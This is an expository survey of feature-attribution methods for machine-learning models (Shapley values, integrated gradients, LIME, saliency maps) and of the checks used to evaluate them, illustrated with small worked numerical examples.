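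One of the models Bordt and von Luxburg studied is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar cases in the training data and predicts the class most of them belong to. Anyone can follow a prediction by looking at the neighbours. But when they broke the classifier down into separate effects and interactions, they found a very high degree of interaction. Its predictions therefore have no natural division into one score per feature, even though people can understand the model quite well.

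### A feature that copies another

Feature importances can be ambiguous even in a model without interactions. Suppose a database stores the same measurement in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each as a difference from the average, so both have a mean of 0. The model returns the first column, so $f = x_1$. For a patient with a value of 4 in both columns, the output is 4, but it is ambiguous how much of that is due to each column.

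The Shapley values depend on how we fill in a column we do not know. We can draw its value at random from the database, ignoring the known column, or we can take the known column's value into account.

| Known columns | Expected output, columns filled in independently | Expected output, given what the data imply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

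With independent replacement, the scores are $(4, 0)$. If we condition on the data, the scores are $(2, 2)$, because knowing either column is as good as knowing both. Researchers call the first pair interventional Shapley values and the second pair observational (or conditional) Shapley values.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and observational scores are each right for some purposes. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while observational scores are true to the data because they also credit features that carry the same information.

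They illustrated this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a simple model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by one kind of Shapley value, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one at a time. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the other kind did. This is expected, since changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't affect the prediction, but an applicant who wants a loan from this particular bank needs to know which changes would lower the predicted risk.

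The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of the genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. The model they trained on this data tended to use only one gene from each group of correlated genes. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. A biologist would want to test all the genes in a correlated group, regardless of which one the model used.

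Feature attributions are supposed to describe the model, which seems to favour the interventional version, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for most applications. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that conditional (observational) scores might lead someone checking a model for fairness to conclude that it used a forbidden feature when it did not. But giving credit to features the model doesn't use can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The observational scores still gave credit to body mass index, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. If the excluded feature were race, an auditor might want to know that the model could be relying on it indirectly.

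*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate about indirect influence and finds serious difficulties on both sides. Conditional scores require an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that taking this estimate directly from the training data can fail. When no two patients share a value for any feature, any one value identifies the patient, so the first feature added always gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score. They trained a linear model on a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and ten features, of which the model used only three. The other seven also received credit in the conditional scores, and a tiny amount of noise in the data would have made all ten scores identical.

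Interventional scores avoid this, but they depend on inputs that never occur. In the two-column database, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ give the same output for every real patient. All three have conditional scores of $(2, 2)$, but their interventional scores are $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ because the models differ on combinations such as a 4 in one column and a 0 in the other. We can compute the output for such a combination from either a formula or a trained network, but the training data did not constrain the network's output there.

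Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, use this fact to explain models they cannot run. Their system takes only a table of inputs and predictions, and estimates Shapley-style scores using patterns it learned from synthetic data. Since different models can produce the same predictions but have different Shapley values, they argue that being true to the data is the only coherent aim when the model is unavailable. Someone who can run the model could also report both kinds of score. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) separates the part of a Shapley value due to the model from the part due to dependencies between features. In our example, the first part would be $(4, 0)$ and the second $(-2, 2)$. The reader learns more from these two parts than from either attribution alone, but no longer has a single answer to how much each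 column contributed.

### What the axioms decide

Many researchers have tried to settle such questions by listing properties, or axioms, that any attribution should have, and finding which methods have them. If only one method satisfies all the axioms, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept that method.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients by axioms that attributions should satisfy. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. An axiom often called dummy requires a score of zero for any feature that can never affect the output. Linearity requires the attribution for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Implementation invariance requires two networks that always give the same outputs to get the same scores, however differently they are built.

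A method that satisfies all these conditions has to add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated gradients uses the straight-line path and is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features equally. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline also treats them equally, and it averages over all the paths that change one feature at a time.

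So at least two methods remain, and they can disagree badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. At $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros, the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature $1/2$, because the output stays at 0 unless both are raised. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

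Sundararajan and Najmi later identified axioms that separate the two methods. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, with a baseline of zeros, the output is 216. Integrated gradients splits this into $(180, 36)$, and the Shapley value splits it into $(170, 46)$. The 5 to 1 ratio in the first split follows from an axiom called proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. The Shapley value instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which requires that if increasing a feature never lowers the output, increasing it never lowers its score.

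Adding each of these axioms to the same short list of others singles out a different one of the two methods, so no method can satisfy the whole combined list. Both axioms sound reasonable, and it is hard to see what fact about the model we could use to decide which to give up. Sarpong and Commey likewise write that, for explainers in general, asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

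Sundararajan and Najmi also found a mistake in Lundberg and Lee's proof for SHAP. Scoring rules other than the Shapley value can satisfy the proof's three conditions. For example, we could always add the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and give each one the change it causes. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with a baseline of zeros, the third feature gets 1 and the others get 0. To exclude this rule, we must also require that interchangeable features get equal scores. Even the repaired theorem doesn't determine whether the scores for the copied column should be $(4, 0)$ or $(2, 2)$, because it doesn't specify how to treat absent features.

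*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that implementation invariance requires an attribution to ignore everything about a model's implementation. Deep SHAP, the fast version for neural networks, does not satisfy this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it gives $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$ if a network computes the product as $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, but $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$ if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. They regard this as a fault, and for most users it surely is. But someone who wants an attribution to describe what happened inside the network could reply that different things did happen. If we accept the axiom, discoveries about a network's inner workings cannot change its correct attribution unless they change what we believe about its outputs.

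The axioms do settle one kind of model quite well. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, then completeness and linearity together force the score of each feature to be its term at the input minus its term at the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline must then agree. (The conditional scores for the copied column are an exception, because they do not satisfy linearity in the relevant sense.)

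### What a user can infer from the scores

Even exact scores can mislead people about a model. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from glucose alone. The baseline is a glucose reading of 100, where the output is 0.3, and the patient's reading is 154, where the output is 0.8. Any complete method must give glucose a score of 0.5. In one model, the output rises steadily with glucose. In another, it peaks at a reading of 140 and is falling at 154. Lowering the patient's glucose slightly would reduce the predicted risk in the first model and raise it in the second, but the score is 0.5 in both.

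Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general theorem about methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A user looks at the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall, or it might change or stay constant. Let the specificity be the worst-case probability of deciding correctly when the first hypothesis is true, and the sensitivity the same for the second. Then for any rule that uses only the attribution,

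$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip, which is right half the time in either case, already reaches this limit.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question, which it nearly always does. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways within the range and to follow a line made of straight segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. As with glucose, we can then always keep the model's behaviour near the patient unchanged and adjust it further away until the score reaches the value we want.

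The theorem shows that because SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, their scores cannot be used to reliably predict the effects of nearby changes to the input. This is not quite how Sarpong and Commey describe the result, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once. In the example, 0.5 correctly measures how much the output differs from its value at the baseline, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict what would happen if the patient's glucose went down. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar mistake by researchers studying clinical trials, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

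The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the attributions to guess whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the guesses by changing the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

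The experimenters got the correct answers to these questions simply by running the model on 20 altered copies of each input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach. They calculate that, if a model's output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect with over 90% probability, and without false alarms, whether the model responds to small changes in ten features. This is slow, but it answers the user's question.

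Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation tells us about the model as a whole. Suppose we know only that the model belongs to some set $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees. After seeing the prediction $f(x_0)$, we can rule out every model that gives a different output at $x_0$. After seeing the explanation too, we can rule out every model that would have had a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the models that are left form a strictly less complex set than before. They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can match random labels $\sigma_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$, on $n$ random inputs:

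$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E} \, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i \, g(x_i)$$

If we know only that the model is differentiable and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, its gradient at $x_0$ is not informative. We can bend any such function in a tiny region around $x_0$ to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if we also know that the slopes are bounded and cannot change too quickly. An explanation can include part of this knowledge. If the developer guarantees that the gradient varies slowly within a certain distance of $x_0$, we then need to know only that all slopes are bounded.

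For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP scores are not informative either, even though SHAP depends on the model's behaviour far from $x_0$. The scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$, and a deep enough tree can output anything elsewhere. If we know a limit on the depth, SHAP is informative for a large enough $n$. Günther and colleagues also consider data that lie exactly on the line $x_1 = x_2$, like our two matching columns. For models that are constant on each square of a grid and average zero on the data, interventional SHAP gives no information about the model's behaviour on real inputs, because changing squares that the line never crosses can produce any scores.

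They conclude that without such guarantees, current explanations are meaningless to an outsider. This is persuasive for someone who knows nothing else about a deep network. But an explanation that is uninformative in their sense can still be correct. One of their negative results covers additive models in which each term is a tree of unlimited depth. For these models, SHAP returns exactly the value of each term minus its average, which is about as good an answer as one could hope for. It still counts as uninformative because it reveals so little about the terms at other inputs. At the other extreme, if we fully understand the model, the set $\mathcal{F}$ contains only that model, and no explanation can be informative because there is nothing left to rule out. The definition measures how much someone who doesn't know the model can learn from an attribution, so someone who does know the model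 can't use it to decide which attribution is right.

### Relevant or irrelevant

Logic provides a more definite notion, relevance, but it is narrower than importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines relevance using abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction when we keep them at their current values, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set removes the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. According to *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an irrelevant feature also never appears in a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of features that we could change to get a different prediction.

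Huang and Marques-Silva found many classifiers for which Shapley values are misleading about which features are relevant. As a small example of the same kind, suppose a car park always charges members 1 euro, and charges non-members 4 euros on weekdays and nothing at weekends. A member who parks on a Saturday pays 1 euro. Membership alone guarantees this fee, so membership is relevant and the day is irrelevant.

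Suppose that all four combinations of membership and day are equally common, so the average fee is 1.50 euros. Learning that the driver is a member lowers the expected fee by 0.50 euros if we learn it first, and raises it by 0.50 if we already know it is the weekend. These changes average to 0, which is the Shapley value of membership. Learning that it is the weekend lowers the expected fee by 1 euro if we learn it first and changes nothing if we learn it second, so the day's Shapley value is −0.50. The day gets all the credit, although membership fixed the fee and the day made no difference to it.

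A defender of the Shapley value can say that both numbers are correct because they describe how our expectation moves from the average fee to the actual one. Learning that it is a weekend lowers that expectation because of what non-members pay. The dummy axiom doesn't apply here, since it covers only features that never affect the output for anyone. But a driver who asks why the fee was 1 euro will learn more from being told about membership. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by noting that its criticism uses the well-established definition from Lundberg and Lee, among others. The counterexamples show that this definition fails to measure relevance, but they refute it as a measure of importance only if we also insist that an irrelevant feature must have an importance of zero.

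Whether a feature is relevant has a definite answer once we specify what counts as the same prediction and which inputs are possible. In the copied-column example, if the two columns can differ, only $x_1$ is relevant to the output of 4. If they must always match, keeping $x_2$ at 4 also guarantees the output, so both columns are relevant. For a network with many continuous features, showing that a feature is irrelevant is also hard, because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of the other features, and no number of test runs can cover them all.

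Relevance also doesn't come in degrees. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, neither value guarantees an output of 6 without the other, so both features are relevant. This is true for any baseline, but it doesn't determine which feature mattered more.

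## When an explanation fails a check, is the explanation or the model at fault?

Researchers usually test an explainer by picking a property they expect every good attribution to have, rather than by settling which definition of importance is correct. If the property is missing, they count it against the explainer. For example, they might expect two nearly identical patients to get nearly identical attributions. If a developer raises the diabetes patient's glucose reading from 154 to 155 and LIME's scores change completely, LIME fails this check. But the network may treat the two readings very differently, in which case the scores should change.

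When an explainer does badly on a check, we can't be sure whether the explainer or the black-box model is at fault. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and knew of no earlier study that had highlighted it, but Sundararajan and colleagues had described it six years before. They could think of no empirical test that would separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or artefacts caused by altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

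A correct attribution can fail a check even when the model is not at fault. Each check relies on an assumption about how the model behaves. If that assumption is false for a particular model, the check's result is misleading, whether the model is good or bad.

### Five kinds of check

Akhavan Rahnama sorts the checks in use into five kinds by the assumption behind each. The first kind, robustness measures, covers both removal tests and stability tests.

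| Kind of check | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Robustness: removal tests | Replacing high-scoring features changes the output a lot, and replacing low-scoring ones changes it little |
| Robustness: stability tests | A small change to the input changes the attribution only slightly |
| Known answer from synthetic data | Accurate scores match the importances that researchers built into the data |
| Known answer from an interpretable model | Accurate scores match those that researchers take from a simple model |
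| Model randomisation | Randomising the model changes the attribution substantially |
| Human-grounded evaluation | People can predict the model's output from an accurate attribution, or would give similar reasons themselves |

According to Akhavan Rahnama, only checks with interpretable models avoid the problem of deciding whether the explanation or the model is at fault, because the correct scores come from the model being explained. With synthetic data, the model may not have learned the patterns that the researchers built into the data. Stability tests, model randomisation and human-grounded evaluation neither remove features nor use a known answer, and the problem of assigning fault affects each of them differently.

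### Stability tests

A stability test measures how much the attribution changes relative to the input. If $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$, a common measure is

$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

where $x'$ runs over all inputs within a small distance of $x$. The numerator is the distance between the two lists of scores, and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs. A low value means that the attribution is stable.

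Suppose a model predicts risk from glucose alone for patients under 50 and from BMI alone for everyone else. Both measurements run from 0 to 1, the output equals whichever one the model uses, and a patient has 0.6 on both. At age 49.99, the gradient is 1 for glucose and 0 for BMI, and at 50.01 these values swap. The two attributions are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart and the inputs are 0.02 apart, so the ratio is about 71. For ages 49.999 and 50.001 it is about 707, and it keeps growing as the ages get closer to 50. The gradient correctly identifies the measurement the model uses at each age, even though the ratio makes it look unstable.

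An explainer that returned the same scores for every patient would have a ratio of 0, the best possible result. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would also do well, because it would give glucose nearly all the credit for both patients, even though the model ignores the glucose of anyone over 50. This happens because almost all of the straight path from age 0 to age 50.01 lies below 50.

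Akhavan Rahnama discusses a similar case, an input close to a decision boundary, and says the model is at fault because its output changes too abruptly. But a model that switches at a threshold isn't necessarily a bad one, since medical guidelines also use age limits.

Ju and colleagues looked for this kind of switching in text models. Sinha and colleagues had shown that changing under 10% of the words in a text, on average, could lower the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by over 20% without changing the text's meaning or the model's prediction. They concluded that LIME and integrated gradients were fragile. Ju and colleagues suspected that the model's reasoning might have changed instead, so they built a film review classifier whose reasoning they could partly see. One part selects 20% of the words in a review, and a second part receives only those words and decides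 whether the review is positive.

They then searched for synonyms that would change the model's selection as much as possible without changing its verdict. By replacing 10% of the words, they got the model to select entirely different words in 31.8% of the reviews, even when synonyms counted as the same word. Replacing 20% raised this to 50.5%. A faithful attribution should change a great deal between the original and altered versions of these reviews.

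Ju and colleagues searched for the worst cases, so we don't know how often ordinary rewording has this effect. The selecting part also reads the whole review, so words that it leaves out can still influence the verdict by affecting which words it selects. But Sinha and colleagues needed to assume that a model reasons the same way when it makes the same prediction for similar inputs, and the experiment shows that we can't infer this.

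Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose a stricter definition of similar inputs. They point out that older tests often compare inputs that the model itself treats differently. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. In their revised test, an altered input $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ only if

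$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the network's raw score for the predicted class, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits that the tester chooses. The result is the average distance between the attribution for $x$ and the attributions for such inputs. To find them, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate image-generating network for every image they test, which takes between 46 seconds and three minutes.

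Kiourti and colleagues compared explainers on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three image datasets. An older stability measure ranked one explainer, Guided Backpropagation, third on a chest X-ray network with 94.5% accuracy but last on one with 76.5% accuracy. Their revised test ranked the explainers in the same order on both networks. They see this as a sign that their test detects weaknesses in the explainer rather than in the network.

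The revised test removes one source of error, but not the one in the age-limit example. Both patients there have an output of 0.6, so the test counts them as similar, and the gradient still fails. A consistent ranking is also weak evidence of accuracy, because an explainer that always returned the same scores would rank first on every network. The condition on outputs was also fairly loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues allowed $F_y$ to differ by up to 5 in the images they show, a difference that can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other scores stay the same.

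Their own results suggest that stability and faithfulness may conflict. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable explainer but did worst on a removal test. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) treat giving similar explanations for similar cases as part of clarity, which helps people understand an explanation, and fidelity to the model as a separate requirement. A doctor may reasonably prefer stable attributions for their clarity, but that preference is no reason to think they are more accurate.

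### Randomising the model's parameters

Another way to test an explainer is to change the model and leave the input alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an attribution for a trained network should change if we destroy what the network has learned. They studied saliency maps, which attribute an image prediction by giving each pixel a score. They replaced the network's parameters with random numbers one layer after another, from the output back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a second version, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

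The plain gradient passed because its maps changed substantially. GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed. Akhavan Rahnama writes that most of the explainers gave similar results for the original and the randomised network, but this overstates the finding, since only Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM clearly failed.

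The integrated gradients maps still looked like the original object after several steps. Their correlation with the original map stayed high if the comparison ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost immediately if it included them. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly had already objected to the use of unsigned scores. They were replying to the team's earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018).

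An example with four pixels shows why the signs matter. The pixels are $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, where 0 is black, and the model computes their weighted sum with weights $(3, -2, 2, -1)$. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the scores $(0, 0, 2, -1)$. If we replace the weights with random ones, such as $(-1, 4, -3, 2)$, the scores become $(0, 0, -3, 2)$. Without signs, both lists rank the third pixel first, the fourth second and the black pixels last, so the attribution seems unchanged. With signs, the two rankings are exactly opposite. The black pixels correctly score 0 whatever the weights are, because the model is additive and these pixels equal their baseline, so part of the original picture should remain visible after randomisation.

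Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images can also make a good explainer fail a check. A picture of a handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so the correct map for a trained network probably shows the digit, and the map for a random network may well show it too.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture consisted of two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for a random network, so Guided Backpropagation passed the redesigned test. The original result still holds for ordinary photographs, where looking at Guided Backpropagation's maps isn't enough to tell a trained network from a random one.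 But the method does respond to the model in some situations, so "independent of the model" is too strong. Yona and Greenfeld also worry that the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between explainers. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that results can also depend on the randomisation technique.

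A further objection concerns the scoring. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient in a removal test, although it did much worse under randomisation. One reason they found is that noise gets good marks. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

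$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about zero and the measured similarity is very low. An explainer that returned a new random picture every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. The gradients of deep networks are themselves rather noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

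The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. We can write the network as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the untouched lower layers and $g$ is the randomised upper ones. If $h$ doesn't respond to the lake behind a fish, neither does $f$, whatever random numbers are in $g$, so a faithful attribution must give the lake a score of zero both before and after the randomisation. Parts of the image that strongly activate $h$ also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups of units are equally large, and every unit in one is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. Then the chance that the weaker group overtakes a positive contribution from the stronger one after randomisation is at most about 3%, by a theorem of Binder and colleagues.

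Akhavan Rahnama argues that the blame problem arises here because neural networks can memorise even random labels, so a randomised model may still make meaningful predictions. But that evidence comes from networks trained on random labels, whereas the main test overwrites the parameters and does no further training. The analysis by Binder and colleagues supports the same conclusion much better.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to repair the test with two new versions. The first averages each attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input, to reduce the effect of noise in the explainer, and randomises the network from the input upwards. Gradient methods did worse than on the original test, as Binder and colleagues would predict. The largest gap in similarity between explainers shrank slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and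 from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

The second version randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the attribution becomes more complex. Complexity here means the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. This avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel, but it adds the assumption that a random network should have more complex attributions than a trained one. In the four-pixel example, both lists consist of two zeros and two other values. If the bins are narrow enough, the two histograms have the same entropy, so the test would detect no change even though every weight in the model is different.

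Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the attribution responds to the parameters at all. That seems right, and it keeps most of what Adebayo and colleagues wanted, since they described their tests as checks to run before using an explainer, not as a verdict on existing methods. If every layer is random and an explainer still returns the same maps for many varied images, the explainer is very probably at fault. A pass tells us much less. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its image classifier's maps changed a lot after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses, but an explainer that produced random noise would also have given different maps.

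### Agreement with people

Many researchers judge attributions by how well they match what people would highlight. SST-2, a collection of film reviews, includes people's ratings of how positive or negative individual words are, and several teams have compared attributions for sentiment models with these ratings. Others measure how much of an attribution falls inside boxes people have drawn around the objects in photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a network may also use an object's surroundings. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly sitting on a leaf, integrated gradients gave high scores to part of the leaf.

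A more serious case is the reading-comprehension model that usually kept its answer when Ju and colleagues deleted the question. It did so for 68.4% of the items it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly. A faithful attribution for such an item could give the words of the question scores close to zero, and would then fail a comparison with human annotations because it accurately described the model.

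Ju and colleagues count agreement with human annotations somewhat in an explainer's favour, but they don't count disagreement against the explainer. Explainers such as LIME never see the annotations, so if their scores match what people highlighted, the match may well come from the model. Even agreement needs some caution, because it can come from the input alone. An edge detector, which has no access to the model, will often outline the same object that a person would.

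Some studies instead ask people to predict the model's output with the help of an attribution. Akhavan Rahnama points out that we can't tell how much of their success is due to what they already know. A diabetes specialist might predict the network's output well even with a useless attribution, and people who know little about diabetes might predict it badly even with an accurate one.

### Comparing explainers on the same model

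Even if we only need to know which explainer is better, we may not find out by testing LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient on the same network with the same inputs. We can attribute the differences between their results to the explainers only if the network's peculiarities affect all three equally.

This works if the network affects every explainer's result equally. For instance, if an erratic network added 5 to every stability ratio, the ranking would not change. But a network's behaviour can also worsen the results of accurate explainers more than those of inaccurate ones. On the model that switches at age 50, the gradient has a ratio of 71 or more, while an explainer that always returns the same scores has a ratio of 0.

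The same can happen with human annotation. Suppose annotators highlight five words in a question, but the model relies on five words in the text. An explainer that finds the model's five words matches none of the annotators' words, while one that ignores the model and always highlights the question matches all five. The reply is right that the difference between their results comes from the explainers, but the check ranks the worse explainer higher.

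Some of the experiments support this. If the network's influence always cancelled out, the older stability measure should have ranked the explainers similarly on the good and the bad X-ray networks, but Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last. (This isn't conclusive, since an explainer may really work better on one network than on another.) Ju and colleagues also compared three explainers on a single sentiment model, but keeping the model fixed did not make the comparison fair, because they could make any of the three come first by changing how their removal test altered the words.

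A comparison on one model is more convincing when we have independent reason to think the check's assumption holds for that model. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so if an estimate of it varies between neighbouring inputs, the explainer must be at fault. For neural networks, Ju and colleagues suggest making the assumption behind stability tests more plausible by training the model to resist small adversarial changes and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The results would then apply only to the more confident predictions of a model trained this way, and an explainer that did well on those might still do badly on other models or less confident predictions.

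## Do tests that remove features measure correctness?

Most numerical comparisons of explainers use removal tests, on the assumption that replacing high-scoring features changes the output more than replacing low-scoring ones. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the explainer and rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value, such as its average in the data, and record the model's new output.
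3. Replace the next feature too, without restoring the previous one, and record the output again.
4. Continue for $L$ steps and average the drops in the output.

Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after $k$ replacements. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), as defined by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \bigl[ f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \bigr] \right\rangle,$$

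where the angle brackets stand for the average over all inputs in the dataset. A higher AOPC is better. Researchers can also replace the lowest-scoring features first, in which case a lower AOPC is better.

In the earlier model of glucose and BMI, the output is 0.8 for the patient, 0.4 without glucose, 0.6 without BMI and 0.3 without either. If an attribution ranks glucose first, the drops are 0.4 and 0.5, and the AOPC is 0.9/3 = 0.30. If it ranks BMI first, the drops are 0.2 and 0.5, and the AOPC is 0.23. The test uses only the order of the features, so it gives the same 0.30 to the Shapley values (0.35, 0.15), to the scores from removing one feature at a time (0.4, 0.2), and to the absurd scores (100, 1).

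There are many variants. For tables of numbers, Rawal and colleagues describe the prediction gap on important features,

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E} \, \bigl| f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \bigr|,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the input after we add random noise to its $n$ highest-scoring features. PGU is the same quantity for the least important features, so a low PGU is good. For text, Sarpong and Commey list comprehensiveness, the drop when we remove the top features, and sufficiency, the drop when we keep only those. Another measure, which its inventors simply called faithfulness, removes each feature separately and correlates the drops with the scores. Akhavan Rahnama points out that nobody has established how large a drop has to be before an attribution passes, and that typical values differ greatly between models and datasets.

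### Features that can replace each other

If an alarm sounds when either of two smoke detectors is on, its output is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Switching off either detector changes nothing, because the other is enough to sound the alarm, but switching off both changes the output to 0. A test that removes one feature at a time therefore gives each detector a score of zero, although together they determine the output. A third input that has no effect on the alarm, such as the colour of the casing, would get the same score. The Shapley values with a baseline of zeros are 1/2 for each detector and 0 for the casing.

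Removing features cumulatively helps. If we remove both detectors before the casing, the drops are 0, 1 and 1, and the AOPC is 0.5. If we start with the casing, the drops are 0, 0 and 1, and the AOPC is 0.25. But the test has to remove enough features. With ten detectors, the output stays at 1 until all ten are off, so a test that removes a fifth of the features would give a perfect attribution and a random one the same score.

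Sufficiency also gives the right answer here, since keeping a single detector preserves the output and keeping only the casing does not. It fails for a machine that starts only when both of its keys are turned. Keeping one key gives an output of 0, the same as keeping an irrelevant part, even though removing either key stops the machine. Reporting comprehensiveness and sufficiency together is therefore sensible, but both can fail on the same machine. If a machine has two pairs of keys and either pair will start it, removing any one key changes nothing, and keeping only one key gives an output of 0.

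Akhavan Rahnama discusses a photograph that a neural network labels as an indigo bunting, a small songbird. Suppose LIME gives high scores to the bird's body, and the network still predicts a bird after the body is removed from the picture. This result would count against LIME in a removal test, but Akhavan Rahnama attributes it to the network's unreliable prediction about the altered picture.

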